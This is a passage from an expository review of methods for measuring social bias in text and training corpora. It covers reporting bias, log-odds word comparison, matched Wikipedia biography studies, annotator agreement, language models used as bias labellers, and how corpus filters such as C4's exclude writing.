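In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) use "reporting bias" to mean the gap between how often something happens and how often it appears in text. In about a trillion words of web pages, "murdered" occurs 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about 101,000 times and planes 83 times, yet plane crashes appeared in the web text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

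People leave out what their readers already assume and report what they find important or interesting. They write "a blue pencil" but seldom "a yellow pencil". This can mislead a program that learns from text. Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its data included only famous people from that time.

Large language models can partly make up for reporting bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects and found that very large models overcame some distortions that smaller ones had amplified. However, models still have trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones, and *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests reporting bias as one reason.

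Markedness may come from reporting bias, the tendency to mention what is surprising, rather than from prejudice. People may write "female carpenter" because most carpenters are men, just as they write "blue pencil" because most pencils are not blue. Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024) tested this in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, using 119 billion words from Reddit and 3 billion from Wikipedia. They counted how often words such as "male" and "female" described people in 37 occupations, and took the share of women in each job from US labour statistics. If surprise were the reason, "female carpenter" and "male nurse" should be common and "female nurse" rare.

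On Reddit, both "male" and "female" labels were more common for jobs with a larger share of women (correlations of 0.42 and 0.50). Surprise could explain "male nurse" but not "female nurse." The size of a job's gender imbalance, in either direction, had almost no correlation with how often people mentioned gender (0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia). Ju and colleagues suggest that people think of women's jobs as more gendered, so gender comes to mind whether a man or a woman does them. Their baseline is rough because it describes American workers in 2023, while a Wikipedia article may be about a French nurse who died in 1870.

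### Is an accurate picture of an unequal world biased?

If most senators are men, a newspaper that covers the Senate will write mostly about men, and concealing this would mislead its readers. Newspapers mention about four men for every woman. *A Large-Scale Test of Gender Bias in the Media* (Shor, van de Rijt and Fotouhi, 2019) argues that this ratio doesn't prove bias, because men hold more of the prominent jobs and the public may be more interested in them. Anyone who alleges bias has to rule out both explanations.

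One study compared public interest in more than 20,000 successful people with their coverage in more than 2,000 news sources, using web searches to measure interest. Women attracted more interest but less coverage than men of similar age and occupational standing. Searches may reflect curiosity about someone's looks as much as their work, so they are an imperfect measure of what belongs in the news. Still, the result counts against the claim that newspapers only follow their readers' interests.

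Another reply is that coverage can be accurate and still objectionable. *A Paper Ceiling* (Shor, van de Rijt and colleagues, 2015) found that women and men were close to parity among people who made the news only once or twice. The overall gap was wide because newspapers concentrate on people at the top of their fields, where men are overrepresented. In an LSE blog post about the study, *why men receive much more media coverage than women* (2015), the researchers suggest that this pattern of coverage may teach readers to see power and newsworthiness as things men have and deserve, though they did not measure this effect. Even so, treating chief executives as newsworthy and nurses as not is a choice, and the facts about chief executives don't justify it.

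Writers also choose which true facts to include and where to put them. Sun and Peng collected Wikipedia articles on celebrities in eight occupations and compared equal numbers of women and men within each. Women's "Career" sections included more weddings, marriages and divorces, while men's "Personal Life" sections sometimes included awards. The researchers couldn't check whether the women had married more often, but even if they had, the writers still chose to put those events under "Career".

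Removing every difference would be a mistake too. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) criticises fairness research for focusing on equal treatment when there are sometimes legitimate reasons to recognise that groups differ. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) counts equal treatment and the recognition of real differences as two parts of being unbiased. For example, if a company fired a woman for being pregnant, her biography should mention the pregnancy, even though no man's biography has a matching sentence.

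### Which words separate two sets of texts?

Researchers have to find a difference in wording before they can explain it, and the obvious calculations give poor results. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) compared what Democrats and Republicans said about abortion in the US Senate in 1999 and 2000. When they subtracted one party's rate for each word from the other's, words like "to" and "the" ranked highest. When they used ratios instead, the highest-ranked words were rare ones such as "Chinese". A common remedy is to delete all grammatical words, but that would remove "her", which matters a great deal in a debate about abortion.

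Their solution, the weighted log-odds ratio, has two parts. It adds some ordinary text to both sets, so that a word needs more than a few uses to look distinctive. It then divides the difference by its margin of uncertainty:

**δ = ln[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + a₀ − y₁ − a)] − ln[(y₂ + a) / (n₂ + a₀ − y₂ − a)]**

**z = δ / √[1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a)]**

Here y₁ and y₂ are the word's counts in the two sets, and n₁ and n₂ are the total numbers of words. The added text has a₀ words, of which a are the word in question. Suppose there are 100,000 words of women's biographies and 100,000 of men's, and the researcher adds 10,000 words of ordinary text to each:

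| Word | Women's | Men's | Added (a) | Difference | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| family | 300 | 200 | 25 | 100 | 1.5 | 4.25 |
| the | 6,100 | 6,000 | 605 | 100 | 1.02 | 0.92 |
| yacht | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 3 | 4 | 1.20 |

For "family", δ is ln(325 / 109,675) − ln(225 / 109,775), or 0.37. Its uncertainty is √(1/325 + 1/225), or 0.087, and dividing δ by this gives a z of 4.25. "The" ties with "family" when ranked by subtraction, and "yacht" comes first when ranked by ratio. Only "family" has a z above 1.96, the usual threshold for a reliable difference.

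With this method, words like "the" and "you" dropped out of the Republicans' top 20 and were replaced by words like "infant" and "brutal". Monroe and colleagues also compared women and men in the Senate. More of the women were Democrats, and a simple comparison would have mixed up gender with party, so they compared only Democrats, and only on abortion. The clearest difference was whether a senator called the pregnant adult a "woman" or a "mother".

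A high z means that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but z also grows with the size of the corpus. With ten times as much text and the same proportions, even "the" would score about 3. In a corpus of billions of words, almost any difference will count as statistically significant, so a researcher also has to look at how large the difference is.

### Matching one biography with another

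On Wikipedia, the words most typical of men's biographies include "season", "League" and "club". This is because a larger share of the men than of the women with articles are athletes, not because editors leave out women's football careers. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that a third factor, here occupation, differs between the groups and also affects the wording.

Field, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, addressed this problem by matching each woman with a similar man. They used 444,045 English articles about living people and the categories that editors had assigned to them. Steve Jobs's article, for example, is in "Pixar people" and "Directors of Apple Inc." For each woman, a program selected the man whose categories were most similar, giving more weight to rare shared categories, such as "American short story writers",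 than to common ones like "Living people". The program also adjusted for the number of categories, because otherwise it tended to choose articles with unusually many or unusually few. The researchers dropped any pair with fewer than two categories in common, which left 64,828 of about 109,000 cisgender women.

The researchers tested the program on groups with no reason to differ from their matches, such as football players from Pennsylvania. A good method should find a comparison group with similar articles, and the program did this better overall than the alternatives they tried.

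Race was harder to compare because of markedness, meaning that categories usually leave race unstated when a person is white. Barack Obama's article is in the category "African American United States senators", while George W. Bush's is in "Governors of Texas". The researchers therefore compared each racial group with Americans whose articles had no racial label. They estimated that about 90% of this comparison group was white.

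Matching changed the answers. The table gives average article lengths in words, with the comparison group second:

| Group | Without matching | With matching |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 902 and 711 | 943 and 959 |
| Hispanic or Latino American | 973 and 711 | 1,017 and 1,027 |
| Asian American | 738 and 711 | 792 and 854 |

Without matching, articles about African American, Hispanic and Asian American people seemed longer than those about other Americans. With matching, the difference disappeared for the first two groups and reversed for Asian Americans. Matching also replaced the sports words on the men's list with "himself" and "wife".

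Wikipedia articles about women were about 16% shorter than those about matched men (669 words against 792) and were available in fewer languages. Earlier studies had found articles about women to be longer. Matching may not be the only reason for the different result, because Field and colleagues also left out very short articles and people who had died, and Wikipedia had changed since the earlier studies.

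The study's strongest evidence comes from comparing articles about the same people in different languages, which holds their lives constant, as in the research on LGBT biographies. In 912 pairs, both the African American person and their match had Spanish articles. These averaged 660 words for the African Americans and 824 for their matches, while the English articles about the same people showed no reliable difference in length. Spanish-speaking readers may still have been less interested in some of the African Americans.

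The result also depends on the comparison group. Articles about African American women were available in more languages than those about similar men with no racial label, but in fewer than those about similar women with no racial label. A study of gender alone would have missed their disadvantage.

Matching leaves out people who have no article. When Donna Strickland won a share of the 2018 Nobel Prize in physics, she had no Wikipedia article, though both of her co-winners had had one since 2005. An editor had drafted an article about her, but others had not considered her notable enough. In *Survival of the Notable*, Huq and Ciampaglia (2024) studied the deletion process from 2001 to 2023 and found that editors nominated women's biographies for deletion sooner than men's. Editors also merged or redirected women's biographies into men's more often than the reverse. Only about 19% of English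 Wikipedia's biographies are about women. If editors demand more of women before accepting an article, the women who have one will be more accomplished than the men they are matched with. Their articles should then be longer, so finding articles of equal length could hide a bias.

### Finding a bias nobody listed in advance

Matching identifies which articles to compare, but not which sentences in them may be biased. People asked to label those sentences often miss subtle bias. Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Implicit Gender Bias*, tried to find it without labels or a list of stereotypes. They trained a program to predict from a comment whether it was addressed to a woman or a man. If the program can still predict this confidently after all clues unrelated to bias are removed, the wording it relies on may be biased.

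The Facebook data included 13.9 million replies to posts by 412 members of the US Congress and 10.7 million replies to 105 other public figures, such as actresses and tennis players.

The innocent clues are the difficult part. "UR hot!" is an unsolicited remark when the post was "I love tennis!", but an answer when the post was "Do I look ok?" If women ask that question more often, the program could learn to associate the answer with women even if commenters treat everyone alike. Field and Tsvetkov removed three kinds of clue:

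1. **What the post was about.** A separate program read each post and estimated the probability that a woman had written it, known as a propensity score. The researchers paired each woman's post with a man's post that had nearly the same score, and discarded posts without a partner. A woman's post scored at 70% might go with a man's post also scored at 70%, even on a different topic. They then kept equal numbers of comments on both posts.
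2. **Who the person was.** The data had 184,000 comments to nine female tennis players and 29,000 to one male player, so "tennis" pointed to a woman. Nobody can list every such trait. The researchers instead used log-odds to calculate how strongly each comment's words pointed to each individual. They then used adversarial training, in which two programs work against each other.
3. **Openly gendered words.** They replaced 66 terms, so that "woman" and "man" both became "person", and removed the names of the people addressed.

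In the adversarial training, one part of the system turned a comment into a list of numbers. A second part used these numbers to predict gender, and a third, the adversary, used them to guess which individuals the words pointed to. The researchers trained the system to keep this total small:

**error in predicting gender + distance between the adversary's guess and equal odds for everyone**

They alternated this with rounds that trained the adversary to guess. To do well, the system had to keep information about women in general and discard information about particular women.

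Matching worked well on the posts. Before matching, the words most typical of congresswomen's posts included "sexual" and "assault", and those most typical of congressmen's included "Obamacare" and "Iran". After matching, the two most extreme word scores fell from 34.0 and 17.9 to 7.7 and 8.5.

The researchers then tested the program on comments to people it had never seen:

| Method | Public figures: correct | Politicians: correct |
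|---|---|---|
| Gendered words replaced, nothing else | 63.8% | 73.2% |
| With the adversary | 65.1% | 77.1% |
| With matching | 56.0% | 46.7% |
| With both | 59.7% | 51.4% |
| Always guessing the more common gender | 64.1% | 82% |

The adversary improved accuracy with and without matching, which suggests that it helped the program learn something that wasn't specific to particular individuals. But the complete method did worse than always giving the same answer. Field and Tsvetkov weren't aiming for accuracy, and a fair comment shouldn't reveal the gender of the person who receives it. Even so, the program's guess about a single comment is weak evidence.

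The researchers also tested the method on posts in which people described slights they had experienced, to see whether it could tell posts about gender from posts about other things, such as race. The complete method was right 57% of the time after training on public figures and 50% after training on politicians. Labeling every post "not about gender" would have been right 56% of the time.

The method is more useful for showing what the most suspicious comments have in common. The researchers took the 500 comments that the program most confidently classed as addressed to women, deleted one word at a time, and recorded how far its confidence fell. For public figures, the words whose removal lowered its confidence most included "beautiful", "love", "bellissima" and "sexo". For politicians, the words were more mixed and included "force" and "situation" as well as "family" and the replacement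 for "husband" or "wife". A separate check gave a similar contrast. Among public figures, sexual words were about three times as frequent in the high-confidence comments as in a random sample of comments to women.

So the bias seems to differ with the woman's role, and a researcher who searched only for remarks about appearance would have missed much of what politicians receive. Some of the contrast may have a cause other than bias. Actresses often post photographs, and the program controlled for the text of a post but not for its pictures, so "beautiful" may be a response to a portrait. Names of US states also remained among the influential words in the training data, so the adversary had not removed every clue about individuals. The study also can't show whether the same people write differently to women and men or whether women attract different commenters.

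### What a control can hide

Controlling for occupation removes differences that come from occupation, including any that began as bias. Imagine 100 women and 100 men who all sing and write their own songs. Editors label 80 of the men "songwriters" and 20 "singers", and do the reverse for the women. Articles about songwriters average 1,000 words and articles about singers 500, whatever the person's gender. The men's articles then average 900 words and the women's 600. If a researcher compares singers with singers and songwriters with songwriters, this 300-word gap disappears, even though the editors' labels caused all of it.

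Field and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect bias in how editors assign categories. Controlling for differences between people can also hide bias when the categories are correct. If employers keep women out of senior posts, a comparison of women and men in equal posts omits the women they excluded. If police officers search Black drivers on weaker grounds, adjusting for the outcome of the stop, as the Oakland body-camera study did, could remove part of the unequal treatment the study set out to measure.

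Researchers should therefore control for occupation when studying whether editors treat similar people alike, as long as the editors did not decide the occupation themselves. If they want to know how a corpus portrays women, they should also report the uncontrolled gap, because a language model trains on all the articles and not only on matched pairs.

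## Can people or language models reliably label subtle bias?

Counts and matched comparisons can show that a corpus treats two groups differently, but someone still has to judge whether a particular sentence is biased. Researchers need these judgements to train classifiers and check their results. They usually pay several people, called annotators, to label the same sentences, then measure how well the labels agree.

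Annotators often disagree about subtle bias because the harm lies in what a sentence implies. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". The speaker doesn't state that women are less qualified, but most listeners will infer that the speaker thinks so, because otherwise hiring more women wouldn't require lower standards. Someone who has just heard a proposal for an easier entrance test might understand the words equally well but take them as a remark about the test.

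### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators can give the same answer for most sentences and still disagree about which ones are biased. Suppose each marks 10 out of 100 sentences as biased, and they give the same answer for 86 of the 100. They both marked only 3 sentences, and each marked 7 that the other did not. If they had picked their 10 sentences at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, because the chance that both mark a sentence is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the chance that neither does is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, for a total of 0.82.

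Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

**κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both annotators had marked half of the sentences, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72. Kappa therefore tends to be low for anything rare, and subtle bias is rare in most text. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to three or more annotators and have much the same interpretation.

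### What does the post imply?

*Social Bias Frames* replaces the vague question "Is this biased?" with narrower ones. Three workers in the United States or Canada read each post and judged whether it could offend anyone, whether the writer meant to offend, and whether it was sexual. If it could offend, they also judged whether it targeted a group. If it did, they named the group and wrote down what the post implied about it, for example that women are less qualified. They also guessed whether the writer belonged to the group, because a reclaimed slur or a self-mocking joke sounds different coming from a member.

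The collection has 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites, with about 34,000 pairings of a group and an implied statement. The workers agreed moderately on most questions:

| Question | Agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Could it offend anyone? | 76% | 0.51 |
| Did the writer mean to offend? | 75% | 0.46 |
| Does it target a group? | 74% | 0.48 |
| Is the writer a member of the group? | 94% | 0.17 |

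The last row has the highest agreement but the lowest alpha. Workers answered "yes" only about 5% of the time, so they would have agreed on most posts by chance. Many of the posts came from forums for offensive jokes or from white supremacist sites, where the bias is often obvious, so agreement on the subtle posts alone could well be lower.

The researchers then trained GPT-2, an early language model, to answer the same questions. It reached an F1 score of 79 for offensiveness. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that were offensive with the share of offensive posts that the model flagged, and 100 is perfect. The model was much worse at stating what a post implied. It tended to produce a stock stereotype about the group unless the post's own words made the implication clear.

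One of the model's failures also casts doubt on the human labels. The writer of the post admits that all-female casts bothered them, but that they had never noticed the hundreds of films without any female characters. The model found no targeted group, while the workers wrote that the post implied women can't play leading roles. But the post reads at least as naturally as satire of people who complain about all-female casts. If it is satire, the researchers counted a wrong answer from the workers as correct.

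### Slights that nobody may have intended

A microaggression is an everyday slight, often unintended, against a member of a marginalised group. "But where are you from, originally?" can be one, because it treats the person as a foreigner. *Finding Microaggressions in the Wild* (Breitfeller, Ahn and colleagues, 2019) collected 2,934 accounts of such remarks from a website where people report them. Software for detecting abuse is little help in finding microaggressions. Google's Perspective, which scores the toxicity of comments from 0 to 1, gave "For a female, you've got backbone" only 0.12.

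Three trained annotators sorted 200 of the accounts by type of microaggression, such as applying a stereotype to someone or dismissing their experience ("It was just a joke! You're too sensitive"). Their agreement (kappa) was 0.46. The accounts came from people who already considered the remark a microaggression, so this figure doesn't show how well the annotators would recognise one in ordinary text.

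Microaggressions are rare in ordinary text. Breitfeller and colleagues found six among 200 random posts from Reddit forums where gender often comes up. To find more, they used disagreement about what is offensive as a clue. They expected women and non-binary people to find sexist microaggressions more offensive than men would, and everyone to react more alike to open insults. Workers imagined that they had written a post and rated how offensive a reply to it was. As expected, the gap between genders was larger for microaggressions from the website than for openly offensive posts.

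The researchers then trained one classifier to predict this gap and another to predict offensiveness. Workers rated the 2,000 posts that the two classifiers ranked highest, and the researchers read the 120 with the widest gaps. Thirteen of these (11%) were microaggressions, compared with 3% of the random posts. But only six of the thirteen came from the gap classifier, and the other seven came from the offensiveness classifier. Some microaggressions had offended men more than women, and the gap classifier ranked posts like these low.

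The types of microaggression also differed between the two sources. About half of the gender-related accounts on the website involved stereotypes, while most of the 19 microaggressions from Reddit treated women as sexual objects or as inferior. Many of the Reddit posts came from forums where men mostly talk to other men, so there may have been no woman present to report them. Nineteen posts are a small sample, but the difference suggests that people's recollections may not be a reliable way to estimate what a corpus contains.

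Programs that screen for racist remarks can also flag the people who describe them. One Reddit user asks, "Do Black people even tan?" Another recalls a white friend calling them "the darkest he would go". In *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media*, Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues (2024) call the first post an act and the second a recall. Platforms have removed recalls by Black users while leaving acts online.

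Gunturi and colleagues collected 2,000 acts and 1,264 recalls, and their best classifier told the two apart 95.4% of the time. This is encouraging, but the task was easier than it sounds. The researchers had found the recalls by searching for phrases such as "As a black woman" and the acts by searching for phrases such as "black people", so the classifier could learn a good deal from those phrases alone. It also only had to choose between acts and recalls, whereas someone auditing a corpus has to find the acts among millions of posts that are neither.

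### The reader's position

Fifteen people from one university checked the labels in that study. Six were Black, and the other nine had Asian or Middle Eastern backgrounds. They agreed well (a kappa of 0.77) after discussing examples together in workshops. Disagreements often arose because the non-Black participants didn't know a stereotype. Some took "Why do Black people like watermelon?" for an ordinary question. Two saw nothing wrong with "Why are all Black people so good at sports?" because it sounded like a compliment, while the Black participants objected that it credits athletes' bodies and ignores their work. Since none of the participants was white, the division depended on knowing what people say about Black people in particular, rather than on whether someone was white.

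Readers also change their ratings when they learn more about the writer. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had workers rate 1,351 tweets, some of them in African American Language (AAL). One set of workers saw only the tweets. A second set also saw each tweet's likely dialect, and a third got instructions to think about the writer's likely race. For the tweets in AAL, the share of "yes" answers was:

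| What the workers had | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The tweet and a prompt about race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the top row are statistically reliable except the one between 26.9% and 23.2%. The wording of the tweets was the same throughout, so the ratings depend on the reader as well as the text. The experiment can't show which ratings were right, because workers may have understood the tweets better once they knew the dialect, or may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Three quarters of the workers described themselves as white, so the figures mostly reflect how outsiders read AAL.

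Annotators' beliefs affect their labels too. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) found that people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in AAL as toxic. More conservative annotators showed the same tendencies.

### Is disagreement noise or information?

Most datasets give each text a single label. *Social Bias Frames* counted "yes" and "maybe" as 1 and "no" as 0, then averaged three workers' answers and rounded, so two votes out of three decided the label. Going with the majority makes sense if the third worker was tired or misread the post, because such mistakes are random and cancel out with enough annotators. A classifier also needs one answer to learn from, and an auditor usually has to report one number.

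Averaging labels works badly when people disagree because of their backgrounds. Of the workers on *Social Bias Frames*, 82% were white and 4% were Black. If each worker had labelled the same number of randomly assigned posts, only about 12% of posts would have had at least one Black reader, and about 1 in 200 would have had a Black majority. A majority vote would almost always have missed a slight that only Black workers recognised. Hiring more workers from the same pool would make this even more likely.

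Keeping every label also has a drawback, because it preserves the judgements of people with racist beliefs alongside those of the people they dislike. *Annotators with Attitudes* therefore calls for interpreting toxicity labels in their social context. Gunturi and colleagues went further and settled disputes by using the labels of the Black participants, the people the remarks target. Six people from one campus can't represent all Black readers, but researchers have to decide whose reading counts, and they also make that decision when they use a majority vote.

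Researchers can test part of the dispute by having the same people label the same sentences again a few weeks later. Mistakes should mostly disappear or occur on different sentences, while differences in outlook should remain. If an annotator calls the watermelon question harmless both times, averaging that answer with the others removes a real difference between readers.

### Scores of 90 and above

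Training corpora are too large to pay people to read in full, so developers want programs to label them. The EU AI Act gives developers another reason. It requires those who build high-risk systems, such as programs that rank job applicants, to examine their training data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. Since August 2025, it has also required developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document, where applicable, their methods for detecting identifiable biases in the data.

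Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, tested how well language models label biased text. They combined 46,781 English texts from twelve existing datasets, including *Social Bias Frames*. The models had to decide whether a text was biased and which of nine characteristics it targeted, among them gender, race, disability and physical appearance. Some models received written instructions, either alone or with a few labelled examples similar to the text. The researchers further trained (fine-tuned) other, much smaller models on about half of the labelled texts.

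| Program | F1 | Unbiased texts it flagged | Biased texts it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (a safety filter), no examples | 68.9 | 18.4% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no examples | 83.4 | 52.7% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ten examples | 88.8 | 55.7% | 4.6% |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL, fine-tuned | 93.8 | 22.5% | 4.7% |

Fine-tuning a small model clearly worked best, but the F1 scores overstate how well all the programs did. About 70% of the texts were biased, so a program that flagged everything would score about 82, almost as high as Llama scored without examples. One source, a dataset of implicit hate, supplied only biased texts, so flagging everything would have scored 100 on them. The fine-tuned model's score of 98.8 on those texts therefore doesn't show that it can handle subtle cases.

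False alarms matter more in a real corpus, where most text is harmless. Suppose 30 of 1,000 posts are biased, roughly the rate of microaggressions in the random Reddit sample. With the error rates in the table, the fine-tuned model would catch about 29 of them and wrongly flag about 218 others, so only one flag in nine would be correct. The model might do better in practice, since many of the benchmark's unbiased texts mention social groups and are harder to judge than a recipe or a football report. But posts that mention groups are the ones an auditor most wants to judge correctly. *When to Invoke* (2026) describes earlier research in which models judging implicit hate often relied on such mentions instead of what the post implied.

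The fine-tuned model's miss rate also varied by characteristic, with a difference of 21 percentage points between the one it handled best and the one it handled worst. Bias about nationality and physical appearance was consistently harder to detect across the methods. The fine-tuned model did much worse on texts aimed at two characteristics at once. Its miss rate for texts about both gender and race differed by up to 31 points from its rates for texts about only one of them, compared with 9 points for Llama with ten examples. A developer who chose the model with the best overall score would therefore get the weaker one for detecting abuse aimed at, say, Black women.

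More recent tests focus on indirect wording. *SDARE-Bench* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on conversations that express stigma politely, using only those that had passed five filters for harmful content. On average, the models correctly judged whether stigma was present in 69% of single messages and 74% of group conversations. The best, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 89% and 98%. The models were much worse at identifying the kind of prejudice, such as fear or pity, averaging 48% and 34%. All eight were open models and several were small, so the strongest current models may do better.

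Detection also depends on how researchers use a model. In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), models given only a prompt found 42% to 59% of implicitly hateful posts, while a system of several cooperating AI agents found 75%, with few false alarms. The system misclassified some posts whose stereotypes made sense only to readers with the relevant social and political knowledge. Non-Black participants in the microaggression study had the same difficulty. *Advancing Harmful Content Detection in Organizational Research* (2025) reports 81% accuracy on microaggressions from combining a language model with Elo ratings, the scoring system best known from chess.

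### Models that learned from the text they audit

A model trained on web text may treat biases common there as normal, so it can miss bias in a corpus and also add its own to the measurements. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, by changing only a clue to a person's identity and checking whether the labels changed.

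In one experiment, Törnberg put different names into 211 short biographies and had 19 models judge the people described. When the name was typical of Black Americans, 18 of the models were less likely to call the person self-disciplined, by 6 percentage points on average. Most effects of names were small, and one went the other way. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, perhaps because developers have worked to reduce this well-known form of discrimination.

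Dialect had far larger effects. Törnberg wrote 35 short texts in both standard English and AAL, with the same content. The models judged the AAL versions professional in tone less often, by 77 points, and the hireability advantage became a disadvantage of 31 points. Of the 19 models, 18 also found toxicity more often in the AAL versions, by 9 points on average. The judgments of tone could be defended because a question about professionalism may only ask what employers conventionally expect, but that doesn't justify the difference in toxicity.

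If an auditor used one of these models to compare posts in AAL and standard English, the model would rate the AAL posts as more toxic even if both sets had the same content, and the auditor would blame the writers. Checking the results with a second model wouldn't help much, because nearly all of these models are biased in the same direction. Törnberg also warns that the usual check, comparing the model's labels with a small sample of human ones, probably won't reveal the problem. The human annotators may share the bias, as the ratings of tweets in AAL suggest.

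Tests of whether models can label subtle bias can be circular, because models help build them. GPT and Gemini models wrote the conversations in the benchmark of polite stigma from labels fixed in advance. Two psychologists rated 100 of the items, and a Llama model then checked every item. If these models don't recognise some form of stigma, the benchmark probably omits it, and benchmark scores won't reveal the omission.

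Auditors can check their own tools with Törnberg's method, by changing a name or dialect in a sample of the corpus and counting how often the label changes. This works only if they already know what to change. For patterns nobody has listed, *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs* (2026) proposes using software only to find statistically significant differences in wording, then having experts and the communities concerned decide which are harmful.

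## Whose writing is missing from training corpora, and why?

Software that misjudges African American Language (AAL) when labeling posts is also used to help select the web pages a language model learns from. A wrong flag from an auditor's classifier makes one measurement inaccurate, but a developer's filter removes the flagged post from the corpus, so researchers who study the corpus later won't find it. Writing can also be missing because people never wrote online or wrote where no program could collect it.

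### Who writes the web, and what a crawler collects

Most large corpora start from Common Crawl. Its crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, adds three to five billion pages a month. It does not save pages that require a login, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), so it misses much of social media, where many people do most of their public writing. Many saved pages also contain little text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), only 58% of 194.9 billion saved pages yielded at least 500 characters.

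Even the English pages in training corpora come mostly from rich countries. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) located the servers hosting 175,000 pages of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) and found that 51.3% of the pages were hosted in the United States. For every 10,000 American pages there were about 340 from India, 10 from the Philippines, 6 from Pakistan and 3 from Nigeria, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. The real gap is probably smaller, because a Nigerian firm, for example, may rent a server in Virginia.

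Developers add sources they consider especially good, and the people who write these are an even narrower group. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on these writers. Most Wikipedia editors are men, and few come from rural areas. OpenWebText, a public imitation of the corpus used to train OpenAI's GPT-2, consists of pages that Reddit users linked to and at least three others approved of. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men and 59% were under 30. News sites such as the BBC and the *Guardian* dominate OpenWebText, and 1% of its websites supply 75% of its documents. Racial minorities made up 17% of American newsroom staff in 2018, compared with 37% of the population.

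Developers train on these sources directly and also use them as examples of good writing when they filter other text for the corpus.

### What happens to one page

Imagine that a hairdresser in Manila has a website in English, with a price list, a few sentences in Tagalog and an offer to style couples for same-sex weddings. Developers combine their filters in different ways, but the page might go through these steps:

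1. **Address list.** A program checks the page's address against a list of banned sites. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes one with about 3.7 million entries for adult content, which schools use to control internet access. It includes some sites where users post their own material, so a harmless page could disappear because of its neighbours.
2. **Language.** Another program estimates the probability that the page is in English. C4 required 99%, while other corpora accept 50% to 70%. The Tagalog sentences lower the estimate.
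3. **Rules.** C4's rules delete every line that has fewer than three words or doesn't end in a full stop or similar mark, which removes the price list. They then delete the whole page if it has fewer than five sentences.
4. **Word list.** C4's list of forbidden words includes "sex", so the phrase "same-sex weddings" is enough to remove the page.
5. **Quality.** A classifier scores how closely the page resembles text that the developers consider good.
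6. **Toxicity.** A classifier trained on posts that people labelled as abusive looks for text like them.

C4 began as 1.4 trillion words and punctuation marks of English text. Several filtering steps reduced this to 198 billion, and a list of forbidden words then reduced it to 156 billion. The list removed about 8% of the remaining documents but 21% of the remaining text, because the documents it removed were on average more than three times as long as those it kept. This is probably because a long document has more chances to contain a forbidden word.

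The quality step needs more explanation, because "quality" could mean almost anything. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier on two piles of text. One held Wikipedia articles, books and pages linked from Reddit, and the other held random web pages. The classifier learned a weight for each word or short phrase, positive if it was more typical of the first pile and negative if it was more typical of the second. To score a new page, it adds up the weights of the words it finds and turns the total, z, into a number between 0 and 1:

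**score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))**

Suppose "according to" has a weight of 0.8, "senator" 0.6, "my" −0.5 and "yummy" −0.3. A page with the first two has a z of 1.4 and a score of 0.80, while a page with the last two has a z of −0.8 and a score of 0.31. OpenAI gave pages with higher scores a better chance of staying in the corpus, while other developers set a fixed cutoff. The score measures resemblance to the first pile, so a well-written page about something else can score badly.

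### A test on school newspapers

Web pages rarely come with facts about their authors, so Gururangan and colleagues used text of known origin. They collected 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 American high school newspapers and used each school's postal code to look up census data on its area. They then rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on the articles.

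Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools or from areas that were richer, better educated and more urban. Each effect was small. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average score for a school's articles rose by one point if local house prices doubled, or if the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher. The effects add up, though. Take two invented schools:

| | School A | School B | Points in A's favour |
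|---|---|---|---|
| Rural population of the county | 10% | 80% | 4.8 |
| Adults with a degree | 50% | 15% | 2.1 |
| Median house price | $400,000 | $100,000 | 2.0 |
| Students | 2,000 | 500 | 1.2 |
| **Total** | | | **10.1** |

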